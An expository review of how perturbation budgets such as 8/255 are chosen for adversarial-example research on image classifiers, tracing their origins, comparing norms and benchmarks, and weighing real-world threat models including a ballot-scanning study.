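# Choosing perturbation budgets for adversarial examples in computer vision

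## What a perturbation budget is and where the usual values came from

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Images are the best-studied case. A program computes a faint pattern of noise and adds it to a photograph that a neural network had classified correctly. The network then labels the photograph an ostrich, though it looks unchanged to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described and named the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and thousands of papers on attacks and defences have followed.

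Almost all work on adversarial examples limits how much the attacker may change an image. This limit is the perturbation budget. Without it, an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat, and the model would be right to answer "cat". The most widely used budget is for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and airplanes. It lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value in the image by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and researchers write it as 8/255. They must choose a budget before they can score a model's robustness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but 0% under attack at 8/255.

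### Perturbation sets, norm balls and robust accuracy

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so a program stores it as a list x of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The image's correct label is y. The perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, and the attacked image is x + δ. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set two conditions for a successful attack. The model's top-scoring class for x + δ must differ from y, and δ must belong to the perturbation set, which contains every change the attacker is allowed to make to that image. They add that people typically choose the set so that every allowed change leaves y as the true label, the class a person would assign to the changed image. Much of the argument about budgets is over whether the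 true label does stay the same.

The usual perturbation set is a norm ball, which contains every perturbation δ whose size under some norm is at most a radius ε. Four measures of size are common.

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value. The 8/255 budget uses this one.
- ℓ2 is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ0 is the number of values changed, by however much. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but everyone files it with the others.)

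The attacked image must also remain an image, so x + δ has to stay between 0 and 1 everywhere.

A perturbation budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides these assumptions into the attacker's goals (causing any wrong answer or a particular one), capabilities and knowledge. The budget falls under capabilities. Knowledge ranges from full access to the model's parameters, the "white-box" case, to seeing only the class the model returns.

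With the perturbation set fixed, the quantity of interest is the worst loss inside it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Increasing ε only adds options for the attacker, so this maximum can never fall.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly for every δ in the ball. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. A better attack might still succeed on some of those images, so the published figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

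### Attacks, training and proofs

A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the most damaging δ inside the ball. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each colour value, whether raising it or lowering it hurts the model more. The method moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction, once. The iterative version in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) replaces the single jump with many small steps and clips the result back into the ball after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method since 2017, is the same procedure with a random starting point:

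1. Pick a random image inside the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that image.
3. Move every value by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value has drifted more than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit, and keep everything between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the model now gets the image wrong.

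*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack. For CIFAR-10, it used 7 steps of size 2 with a perturbation budget of 8, enough to move from the center of the ball to its edge and partly back.

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest δ that changes the prediction, so it needs no radius and returns a distance for each image. Szegedy and colleagues posed this as minimising the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, subject to the model returning a chosen wrong label and the image staying in range. The exact problem is too hard, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, and searched over the weight. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) starts from the same formulation and provides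 stronger solvers for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

The results of the two kinds of attack are directly related, because a model withstands radius ε on an image exactly when the smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. In 2019 measurements by Dong and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a median smallest perturbation of 0.030 against one iterative attack. This is just under 8/255 (0.0314), so the network's accuracy at 8/255 was just under half, at 48.3%. An undefended network had a median of 0.002, about half of one colour step, and its accuracy at 8/255 was zero.

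Adversarial training puts the worst-case loss inside the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where S is the perturbation set. In practice the trainer runs PGD against the current model on each batch of images, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images in place of the clean ones. The radius has to be chosen before training starts, and robustness has a price. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. With adversarial training at radius 8 it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step attack.

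Certification proves that no perturbation in a given ball changes the model's prediction on a given image, which a failed attack cannot show. The share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, though often a very loose one if the network was not trained for certification. The ℓ∞ ball is the default here too. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) considers only this ball and describes that choice as standard for certified training.

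AutoAttack, the package that RobustBench runs on the models it ranks, combines four attacks: two variants of PGD that adjust their own step sizes and use different loss functions, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and the Square Attack, which needs no gradients. They run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and need no tuning by the user. The results vary little between runs. When Croce and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-10 evaluation with four random seeds, robust accuracy was 62.82% with a standard deviation of 0.016 points. Because the attack is standardised, the main choices left are the norm and the radius.

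### Where the radii came from

In the first paper, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the nearest adversarial image instead of fixing a radius in advance. They reported its distance as the root-mean-square change per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale. For simple networks on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale handwritten digits, the average ranged from 0.058 to 0.14. For AlexNet, a much larger network for ImageNet photographs, the average distortion was 0.0065, which is under two steps out of 255 if it uses the same formula. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a repeat of the attack, with a mean of 0.089 on an MNIST network and 0.0107 on VGG16, another ImageNet network. The exact figures differed, but the gap between the two datasets was still wide.

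These distances reflect the networks at least as much as the images. For the three linear classifiers in the 2013 paper, all tested on the same digits, the average distance rose from 0.062 to 0.1 to 0.14 as the penalty on large weights increased. A budget based on a typical distance from this table would therefore differ for each model. Later researchers did take from the paper the expectation that the changes should be too small for people to notice and should not alter the object's class.

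Goodfellow and colleagues gave the first argument for a particular size. Digital images often use 8 bits per value, they observed, so the camera or the file format discards anything finer than 1/255 of the full range. If every element of a perturbation is smaller than that, it is not rational for a classifier to respond to it. This leads naturally to the ℓ∞ norm, because the precision limit applies to each value separately. Their well-known ImageNet demonstration used ε = 0.007, which they explained as the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet, the network under attack, had converted it to real numbers. (On a plain 0-to-1 scale one step is about 0.0039, so the conversion evidently stretched the range.)

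The argument from pixel precision is good, but it supports only a tiny radius. An image file cannot record a change smaller than one step (1/255). A change of eight steps survives saving and loading, so pixel precision does not justify using 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

The same paper did not apply the precision limit to its other datasets. On MNIST it used 0.25, a quarter of the full range, and gave a separate reason in a footnote. MNIST images are essentially binary, with each pixel meaning "ink" or "no ink", so one may expect a classifier to handle perturbations in a range of width 0.5, and people can still read the perturbed digits. On CIFAR-10 it used 0.1 without giving a reason. This value applied to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it does not convert directly into steps out of 255.

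In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised an early objection to the choice of norm, calling the infinity norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice". It assigns the same size to a change of ε in one corner pixel and a change of ε across the entire picture, though the two are very different to a person. They thought the point mattered little in practice, and used ℓ2.

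Meanwhile, researchers attacking ImageNet models tried a range of radii. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the fast gradient sign method produced top-1 error rates of around 63 to 69% for radii from 2 to 32. The error rate hardly changed over this sixteenfold range, so results like this could not have given researchers a reason to choose one radius over another.

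The values that became standard, 0.3 on MNIST and 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10, come from Mądry and colleagues. They wrote that a perturbation set should capture perceptual similarity between images, and they took the ℓ∞ ball from Goodfellow's paper as a natural candidate while calling for more comprehensive notions. They give no reason for the two numbers in the main text. The MNIST value is near Goodfellow's 0.25 but exceeds the range that the ink argument was meant to cover, and 8 lies among the values already tried on ImageNet. Either could have been carried over from earlier work, though nothing in the paper confirms this.

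An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier can then tell what the original showed. This rules out budgets above 0.5 but doesn't help choose among smaller ones.

Another possible reason for choosing 0.3 comes from outside the group that built the MNIST defence. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) retrained the defence at every radius from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and tested each version with the attack used to train it. Accuracy on attacked digits was 95.53% at 0.1, 92.65% at 0.2 and 91.14% at 0.3. At 0.4 it fell to 11.35%, as did accuracy on clean digits. A network that labels every image "1" would get the same score, since 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images are ones. On this evidence, 0.3 was the largest of the tested radii at which the defence could be trained.

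Sharma and Chen attribute the failure to the visible distortion at such radii. The grey-square limit does not explain it, because 0.4 is still below 0.5. If every pixel in a digit were either 0 or 1, an attack at radius 0.4 would leave black pixels at 0.4 or below and white ones at 0.6 or above, so rounding each pixel would recover the original. Real MNIST digits have some intermediate greys along their strokes, which complicates this argument, but a robust classifier at 0.4 still looks quite possible in principle. The collapse therefore seems to result more from one architecture and one training recipe than from the digits. Basing a budget on it would also be backwards, since the attacker's strength would then depend on what the defence can withstand. There is also no sign that it was the original motive, as the retraining came afterwards.

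Three years later, Croce and colleagues brought the customary budgets closer to a rule with RobustBench, which fixed ε at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. The paper describes these values as thresholds "established in the literature", chosen so that an image's true label should stay the same. It gives no derivation or test with human viewers to show that the label does stay the same.

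About a year before RobustBench, Dong and colleagues built a benchmark with some different budgets. Both benchmarks used 8/255 for CIFAR-10, but Dong and colleagues set the ℓ2 radius there to 1.0, twice RobustBench's, and the ImageNet radius to 16/255, four times RobustBench's. Three of the ImageNet defences they tested had been built for 16/255.

Once 8/255 was established, switching to another value became awkward. Mądry and colleagues had released their networks with a public challenge to break them, which limited attackers to 0.3 on MNIST. Croce and colleagues note that testing new ℓ∞ attacks on those models became common practice. RobustBench then matched its threat models to the ones used to train submitted defences. A team with a good reason to train at 6/255 would find few published results to compare with its own.

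### Converting between norms, resolutions and datasets

A radius is meaningful only together with its norm, the number of values in the image and the scale of those values. An ℓ∞ radius of ε lets an attacker change each of an image's d values by up to ε, so the ℓ2 length of the change can be as large as ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The fast gradient sign method can reach this maximum because it moves every value by the full ε unless the value reaches black or white first.

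The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets each allow changes that the other forbids, so the ℓ2 budget is not simply the weaker of the two. With an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, an attacker can change every value in the image by about 2.3 steps, change 254 values (one in twelve) by 8 steps each, or change a single value by 127 steps. The ℓ∞ budget forbids the 127-step change but allows an 8-step change to every value, which the ℓ2 budget forbids.

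Either an ℓ2 or an ℓ∞ ball can be enlarged to contain the other, but the radius required is well above the usual budget. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball that contains every perturbation allowed at ℓ∞ = 8/255 needs a radius of 1.74. An ℓ∞ ball that contains every perturbation allowed at ℓ2 = 0.5 needs a radius of 0.5, which lets the attacker turn any image uniformly grey. A guarantee in one norm therefore usually implies little about the other. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes the same mismatch in network data, where a certificate for an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 does not cover an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The certified radius would have to be larger by a factor of the square root of the number of features, the same factor that gives 1.74 for CIFAR-10.

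With ℓ1, the attacker has even more freedom. A total of 10 lets the attacker change ten values from black to white, or about 319 values by 8 steps each. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) restricts this freedom by capping the change to any one value at c while holding the ℓ1 total fixed. A cap of 1 gives the ordinary ℓ1 budget. Each smaller cap gives a perturbation set inside the previous one, so the attacker is weaker even though the nominal budget is the same.

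Budgets with the same number can limit different quantities. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) uses a budget of 4/255, the same number as RobustBench's ImageNet setting. RobustBench's is an ℓ∞ budget, so no value can change by more than 4/255. The paper's budget limits the average absolute change per value, with separate caps on individual values. Where those caps permit, half the values could change by 8/255 while the rest stay the same.

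Image resolution also affects how much change an ℓ2 budget allows. For a fixed change per value, the ℓ2 length grows in proportion to the side of the image. ImageNet models commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, with sides seven times longer than those of CIFAR-10 images. Changing every value by 4/255 therefore gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1 on ImageNet, compared with 0.87 on CIFAR-10. If the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 is used on ImageNet, it allows an average change of about a third of one colour step per value.

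Tanay and Griffin demonstrated the scaling experimentally. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish threes from sevens at 28 by 28 pixels, and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Making the classifier misclassify 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, a ratio close to that of the side lengths. They reported that the perturbations looked equally strong.

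Benchmarks have dealt with differences in image size in two ways. Dong and colleagues divided the ℓ2 length by the square root of the number of values, which gives a root-mean-square change similar to the 2013 measure. They set the ImageNet limit at √0.001, or about 8 steps per value at any image size. Their CIFAR-10 limit of 1.0 omits the division and comes to 4.6 steps per value, so the benchmark treated the two datasets differently. Croce and colleagues kept ℓ∞ at 4/255 for every ImageNet model regardless of input size, because ℓ∞ constrains each value independently. This keeps the maximum change per value constant, but an attacker can change more values in a larger input, and they concede that the search space is therefore not fully comparable across defences.

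No formula converts a perturbation budget for one dataset into a suitable budget for another. The MNIST radius of 0.3 equals 76.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 radius in the same norm. This larger radius was defensible because each pixel of a handwritten digit is either ink or paper, and remains recognisable as one or the other after a large shift. A photograph of a cat doesn't tolerate such large shifts, because its intermediate tones carry information.

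The table puts the usual settings on a common scale. For ℓ∞ budgets, the third column gives the limit on the change to each value. For ℓ2 budgets, it gives the change per value when the attacker spreads the budget evenly. ImageNet lengths assume images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Setting | Radius | Steps out of 255 per value | Largest ℓ2 length | Reason given for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, Goodfellow and colleagues | 0.25 | 63.8 | 7.0 | Pixels are nearly binary |
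| MNIST, ℓ∞, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.4 | None in the main text |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 8 | 1.74 | None in the main text |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, Croce and colleagues | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 | Established in the literature |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, Dong and colleagues | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 | None in the main text |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, Croce and colleagues | 4/255 | 4 | 6.1 | Established in the literature |
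| ImageNet, ℓ∞, Dong and colleagues | 16/255 | 16 | 24.3 | None in the main text |
| ImageNet, normalised ℓ2, Dong and colleagues | √0.001 | 8.1 | 12.3 | None for the size; normalised because input sizes differ |

Budgets are also easy to confuse because papers use different scales. "ε = 8" on a 0–255 scale and "ε = 8/255" on a 0–1 scale are the same budget, while Goodfellow's 0.007 and 0.1 apply to images after preprocessing. Anyone comparing two papers has to check whether the radius applies before or after the network rescales its input.

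### The old values in current work

The 2017 value, 8/255, is still the default. The leaderboard on the RobustBench site is headed "CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 8/255". In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks of varying robustness and used 8/255 because it is "the most common CIFAR case". That is a sensible reason for anyone who wants results comparable with a decade of earlier work, but it doesn't establish whether eight steps is the right amount.

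The 8/255 budget has remained in use despite criticism. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) called AutoAttack at 8/255 unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors identified the attacked images almost perfectly. It also warned that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's do not generalise to higher resolutions, where gradient-based attacks seemed even easier to detect.

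Some recent work uses much smaller radii. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), which tests image encoders such as ResNet-50 and CLIP, treats an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 as a high-radius stress check and sweeps down to a quarter of one colour step. Larger budgets would leave little to measure, because the encoders' median retention under a short attack fell from about 67% at 0.25/255 to 33% at 0.5/255. Both radii are below the precision of an 8-bit file, the only range where the 2014 argument by Goodfellow and his colleagues applies as they stated it.

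## Deciding what the budget is meant to represent

A perturbation budget can represent what a real attacker can do, the changes a reliable system should withstand whatever their cause, or the changes that affect models but that people ignore. These purposes lead to different budgets, but papers often conflate them.

Suppose a website uses a classifier to catch banned pictures. If the budget is meant to model an attacker, the perturbation set should contain whatever someone would do to get a picture past the filter, such as cropping it, mirroring it or adding a thick border. Hardly any of these changes fit inside a small norm ball. If the budget is meant to measure reliability, with or without an attacker, the set should contain the changes that will occur in use, such as camera noise and compression, along with any others that preserve the picture's content. Engineers look at the worst case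 because it covers changes they did not think to list. If the budget is meant to compare the model with human vision, the limit has to be based on human perception, and the smallest perturbation that fools the model may be more informative than its accuracy at any fixed radius.

Probably few, if any, products sort 32-by-32 photographs into categories such as airplanes, cats and trucks, so the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 does not describe any particular attacker. It could still serve the other two purposes if changes of this size preserve the true label or go unnoticed.

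### The rules of the game

The fullest argument against treating norm balls as a security measure comes from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, which leaves out any requirement that the change be small. They then sort attackers by where the starting image comes from and what the attacker may do with it. This gives five "action spaces":

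- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that no person can detect. They found no compelling example.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an image and may change it visibly, as long as it still shows the same thing. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to show that match, but the viewers will put up with odd cropping.
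- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may make any input from scratch if it looks ordinary to a person. A banned visitor who has to pass both a face-recognition camera and a guard can wear any disguise that looks like a real face.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may make anything that carries a certain payload. A spammer's picture has to contain the advertisement.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may present anything at all. A thief can hold whatever he likes in front of a stolen phone that unlocks by face.

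Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty defence papers in which the attacker is given a randomly drawn image and must stay within a norm ball around it. Of their five types of limit on attackers, the closest to this is the indistinguishable perturbation. They looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker would face that limit and could not find one. Subtlety often helps an attacker deny the attack or continue it for longer before anyone notices, but an attacker who cannot be subtle may go ahead anyway or start from a different image.

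In the most common motivating story, an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it and crashes. This takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual software. The attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

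Other attack scenarios in the literature fail for similar reasons. A driver who subtly alters a licence plate gains little if a misreading only sends the photograph to a human reviewer, whereas a spray that overexposes the plate in photographs stops the reviewer from reading it too. Even if an altered cheque fools the machine that reads it, a bank teller still compares the image with the transaction.

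Two of their examples were already happening. Video pirates crop films, re-film a television screen, or hide a film inside a 360-degree video to get past copyright filters. Spammers avoid detection by putting their text in pictures composed from scratch, so there is no original picture on which to centre a norm ball.

They object to norm-based limits only when the limits are unexplained. They exempt an earlier study of spam filters that used ℓ0 to limit the attacker, because it gave a realistic reason for the limit.

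They also tested attacks that the standard rules leave out, using the MNIST defence that Mądry and colleagues had trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. One attack changed only the background, leaving each digit and the two pixels around it alone. The digits stayed readable, but the defence classified none of them correctly. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six attempts to find an error. The background changes were so large in every norm that any ε big enough to include them would also include images of other digits.

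### Attackers who change nothing

Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking any proposed set of rules against a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, fooled it this way with a granola bar and a traffic cone.

Adversarial training can make it easier to find a mistake by submitting unaltered photographs, because it lowers accuracy on clean images. An attacker would need about eight tries on average against the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 8/255, which misclassifies 12.7% of clean images, and about 21 against the ordinary network, which misclassifies 4.8%.

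Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with the others on how to weigh these errors, and the paper prints his view separately. He argues that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and that an attacker can exploit a predictable error even if such errors are rare among natural images. He would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In his example, an adversarially trained model outperforms an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs are attacked.

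The same calculation can be done for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Let p be the share of inputs that an attacker has perturbed. The trained network errs on 54.2% of attacked images, and an ordinary network on practically all of them. The two have equal error rates when

$$4.8(1-p) + 100p = 12.7(1-p) + 54.2p$$

which gives p ≈ 0.15. If all errors cost the same, adversarial training at 8/255 therefore pays off only when attackers account for more than about one input in seven, and only when they keep to the 8/255 limit. This is a high share for most systems, though errors that an attacker picks may well cost more than accidental ones.

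### What attackers have been seen to do

Later studies looked for evidence of how people evade deployed systems. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate a bank or another trusted site to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found techniques that attackers had known for decades.

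*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) lists blurring, cropping and misspelling as the tricks phishers used against a deployed detector. These tricks make very large changes to pixel values. Cropping a screenshot shifts everything in it, so a pixel value can change by up to 255 steps where black text moves onto a white background.

It is unclear how much the 9,000 pages can prove. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes them as pages that evaded the detector, but the original presentation describes them as pages that the detector classified with low confidence and sent to experts. A well-made gradient attack would have made the detector misclassify the page with high confidence, so the page would never have reached the experts. The sample is therefore biased against the attacks in question. Apruzzese and colleagues' answer to whether real attackers compute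 gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

A field study of phishing email avoids part of this problem by starting from attacks that got through. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues collected messages that had passed every security layer at five companies and were reported by users over ten months. To analyse them, the researchers had to build a tool to overcome cloaking, which hides a malicious page from automated visitors. An attacker who can keep the scanner from seeing the page has no reason to perturb its pixels. This evidence is limited, however, because the messages evaded email filters rather than image classifiers, and the sample excludes attacks that users did not find suspicious.

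MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes more technical cases. In one, the attackers collected information about Proofpoint's email detector, trained a copy of it and designed adversarial examples against the copy. However, the catalogue mixes attacks found in the wild with exercises by security testers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) found recurring problems with calling the catalogue's cases "real-world". In some, the attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants. In others, academics carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.

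The main limits on attackers are money, time and access. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector in as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that human effort should count among the resources an attack requires, and they note that only three of the 88 adversarial-learning papers they reviewed from leading security conferences gave any cost in money. Facebook's spam system, another of their cases, has early layers designed to block attacks that need many queries. It also delays its verdict, so an attacker cannot easily tell which change worked.

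None of these limits translates into a number of colour steps. Where the evidence suggests a limit on the image itself, that limit concerns the image's meaning. Hao, Diwan and colleagues based their LogoMorph attack on the observation that users overlook large changes to a company's logo as long as the logo keeps its meaning. In the 2018 terms, this is a content-preserving attack. Although researchers developed it, it is consistent with what criminals have been seen to do.

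### A budget worked out from an application

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, specified a system and an attacker before considering radii. Most American voters fill in a small bubble next to a candidate's name, and a machine scans the ballot to detect which bubbles are marked. The attacker in the study has compromised the company that prints the ballots. He wants to print a bubble that looks empty to the voter but that the machine counts as a vote. He cannot erase a vote, because the voter marks the ballot after it is printed.

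This is close to the case that Gilmer and colleagues could not find in 2018. The attacker has to start from an empty bubble, and a person will inspect the result. The altered bubble only has to look empty to the voter, not identical to a clean one, but the voter can compare it with the other candidates' bubbles on the same sheet. The usual assumption of a white-box attacker is also reasonable, since the newest federal guidelines for voting machines require manufacturers to publish how their machines classify marks. The threat remains hypothetical because no manufacturer had a machine certified to those guidelines, and the study attacked six models of its own.

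Mahmood and colleagues worked out how often the attack has to succeed. In their example, a candidate leads by two points and 12% of voters leave that contest blank. All ballots carry the altered bubble for the trailing candidate, and the machine misreads one in ten. Misread blank ballots become votes for him. When a misread ballot is marked for his opponent, the machine detects two votes and returns it, but 30% of these voters resubmit it anyway, and it counts for nobody. The trailing candidate finishes about half a point ahead. (The paper's starting shares, 41.5% and 39.5%, do not add up to 88%, but 45% and 43% give the same outcome.) A model with 90% robust accuracy would therefore not be safe enough, although that would be an excellent score on CIFAR-10.

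The study tested ℓ∞ radii of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 255 out of 255 on greyscale bubbles of 40 by 50 pixels. The researchers printed the altered bubbles on an office laser printer and scanned them. Printing and scanning made even unaltered bubbles darker and noisier, and the models' accuracy fell from over 99% to under 90% until the team placed a noise-removing network in front of them. The table gives the percentage of 500 empty bubbles that each model still classified as empty after printing and scanning.

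| Model | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 84.8 | 98.4 | 22.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small convolutional network | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-16 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-20 | 99.4 | 100 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 80.4 |
| Twins (transformer) | 100 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT (transformer) | 100 | 100 | 97.4 | 13.6 | 0 | 0 |

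Before printing, all six models scored zero at 16/255. Printing removed most of the attack's effect on some models and little of it on others. At 16/255, three of the six still failed on more than one printed bubble in ten, enough to change the election in the example. The results for Twins hardly vary with the radius, and those for ResNet-20 fall and then rise. Mahmood and colleagues call this unexpected and note that their attack did not account for the noise from printing and scanning.

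They consider perturbations of up to 8/255 unnoticeable on a screen and up to 16/255 unnoticeable on paper. They chose both limits by their own judgement and did not test them on voters. Still, they set different limits for the same bubbles on screen and on paper. A visibility limit established for CIFAR-10 images on a monitor likewise might not hold for the same images in print.

The perturbation radius must be large enough for the signal to survive printing but small enough that voters don't notice it. Neither limit is fixed. For example, a better printer would preserve weaker signals, and companies that print ballots commercially have better printers.

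The ℓ∞ norm fits this case less well than the radius does. Mahmood and colleagues chose it because it is widely used, and they leave other norms to future work. A monochrome laser printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots. At 1,200 dots per inch, it has 36 dots for each pixel of a 200-dot-per-inch scan. Darkening a white pixel by 16/255 adds about two black dots out of the 36, and darkening it by 8/255 adds about one. Each added dot is a full change from white to black, so the ℓ∞ radius describes the file sent to the printer rather than the printed page. A budget for the page might instead count the dots or limit the area they cover.

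### Which defences of the norm ball support a particular radius

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend norm balls but concede much of the criticism. They write that the norm-bounded attacker is too weak, because real attackers do not restrict themselves to norm-bounded changes, and too strong, because he controls every pixel of the input. They acknowledge that practitioners deploy models with no protection and rarely adopt certified defences. But they regard resistance to small norm-bounded changes as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses.

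Robustness within a small norm ball is a sound minimal requirement if every change in the ball preserves the image's content. An attacker who may make any content-preserving change can then make all of those changes, so a model that fails inside the ball also fails against this attacker. Even if a model withstands every change in the ball, it may still be easy to fool with other changes, as the MNIST defence was.

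The ballots show that the attacker must also be able to deliver the perturbation. At 16/255, the small convolutional network misread every empty bubble when the images stayed digital, but none after they were printed. Its failure on the norm-ball test did not carry over to printed ballots, at least against an attack that did not account for printing.

This argument supports a small radius, but not 8/255 in particular. The undefended CIFAR-10 network that Dong and colleagues measured typically failed at about half a colour step. A minimal requirement of 1/255 would therefore have exposed its weakness just as well, and it would be much easier to argue that a change that small leaves the image's content intact.

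Another defence of norm balls is that they let researchers measure progress. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended them in their 2014 paper as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder ones. The ball also saves the work of labelling. If changes smaller than ε never alter the class, every image in the ball can take the original's label without anyone checking it. A forum post on the 2018 paper, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, argues less flatteringly that norm balls are popular because one short equation defines the problem and nobody needs to know anything about the application.

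Researchers disagree about whether solutions to the norm-ball problem also help against other kinds of attack. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that the best solutions amounted to optimising the metric directly and seemed not to generalise in this way. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018) compares the field to a person who searches for lost keys only under the streetlight. Mangal and colleagues cite later work in which norm-ball robustness came with better resistance to other changes, features more useful for new tasks and more interpretable predictions. The two positions are compatible, since training against norm-bounded attacks can help with other changes without protecting against an attacker who searches for the worst of them.

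To measure progress, researchers need a shared radius at which models' accuracies differ. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 separated adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones, but several other radii would have done so too. A radius chosen for this purpose should grow once most models do well at it, whereas a safety requirement should not change just because models have improved.

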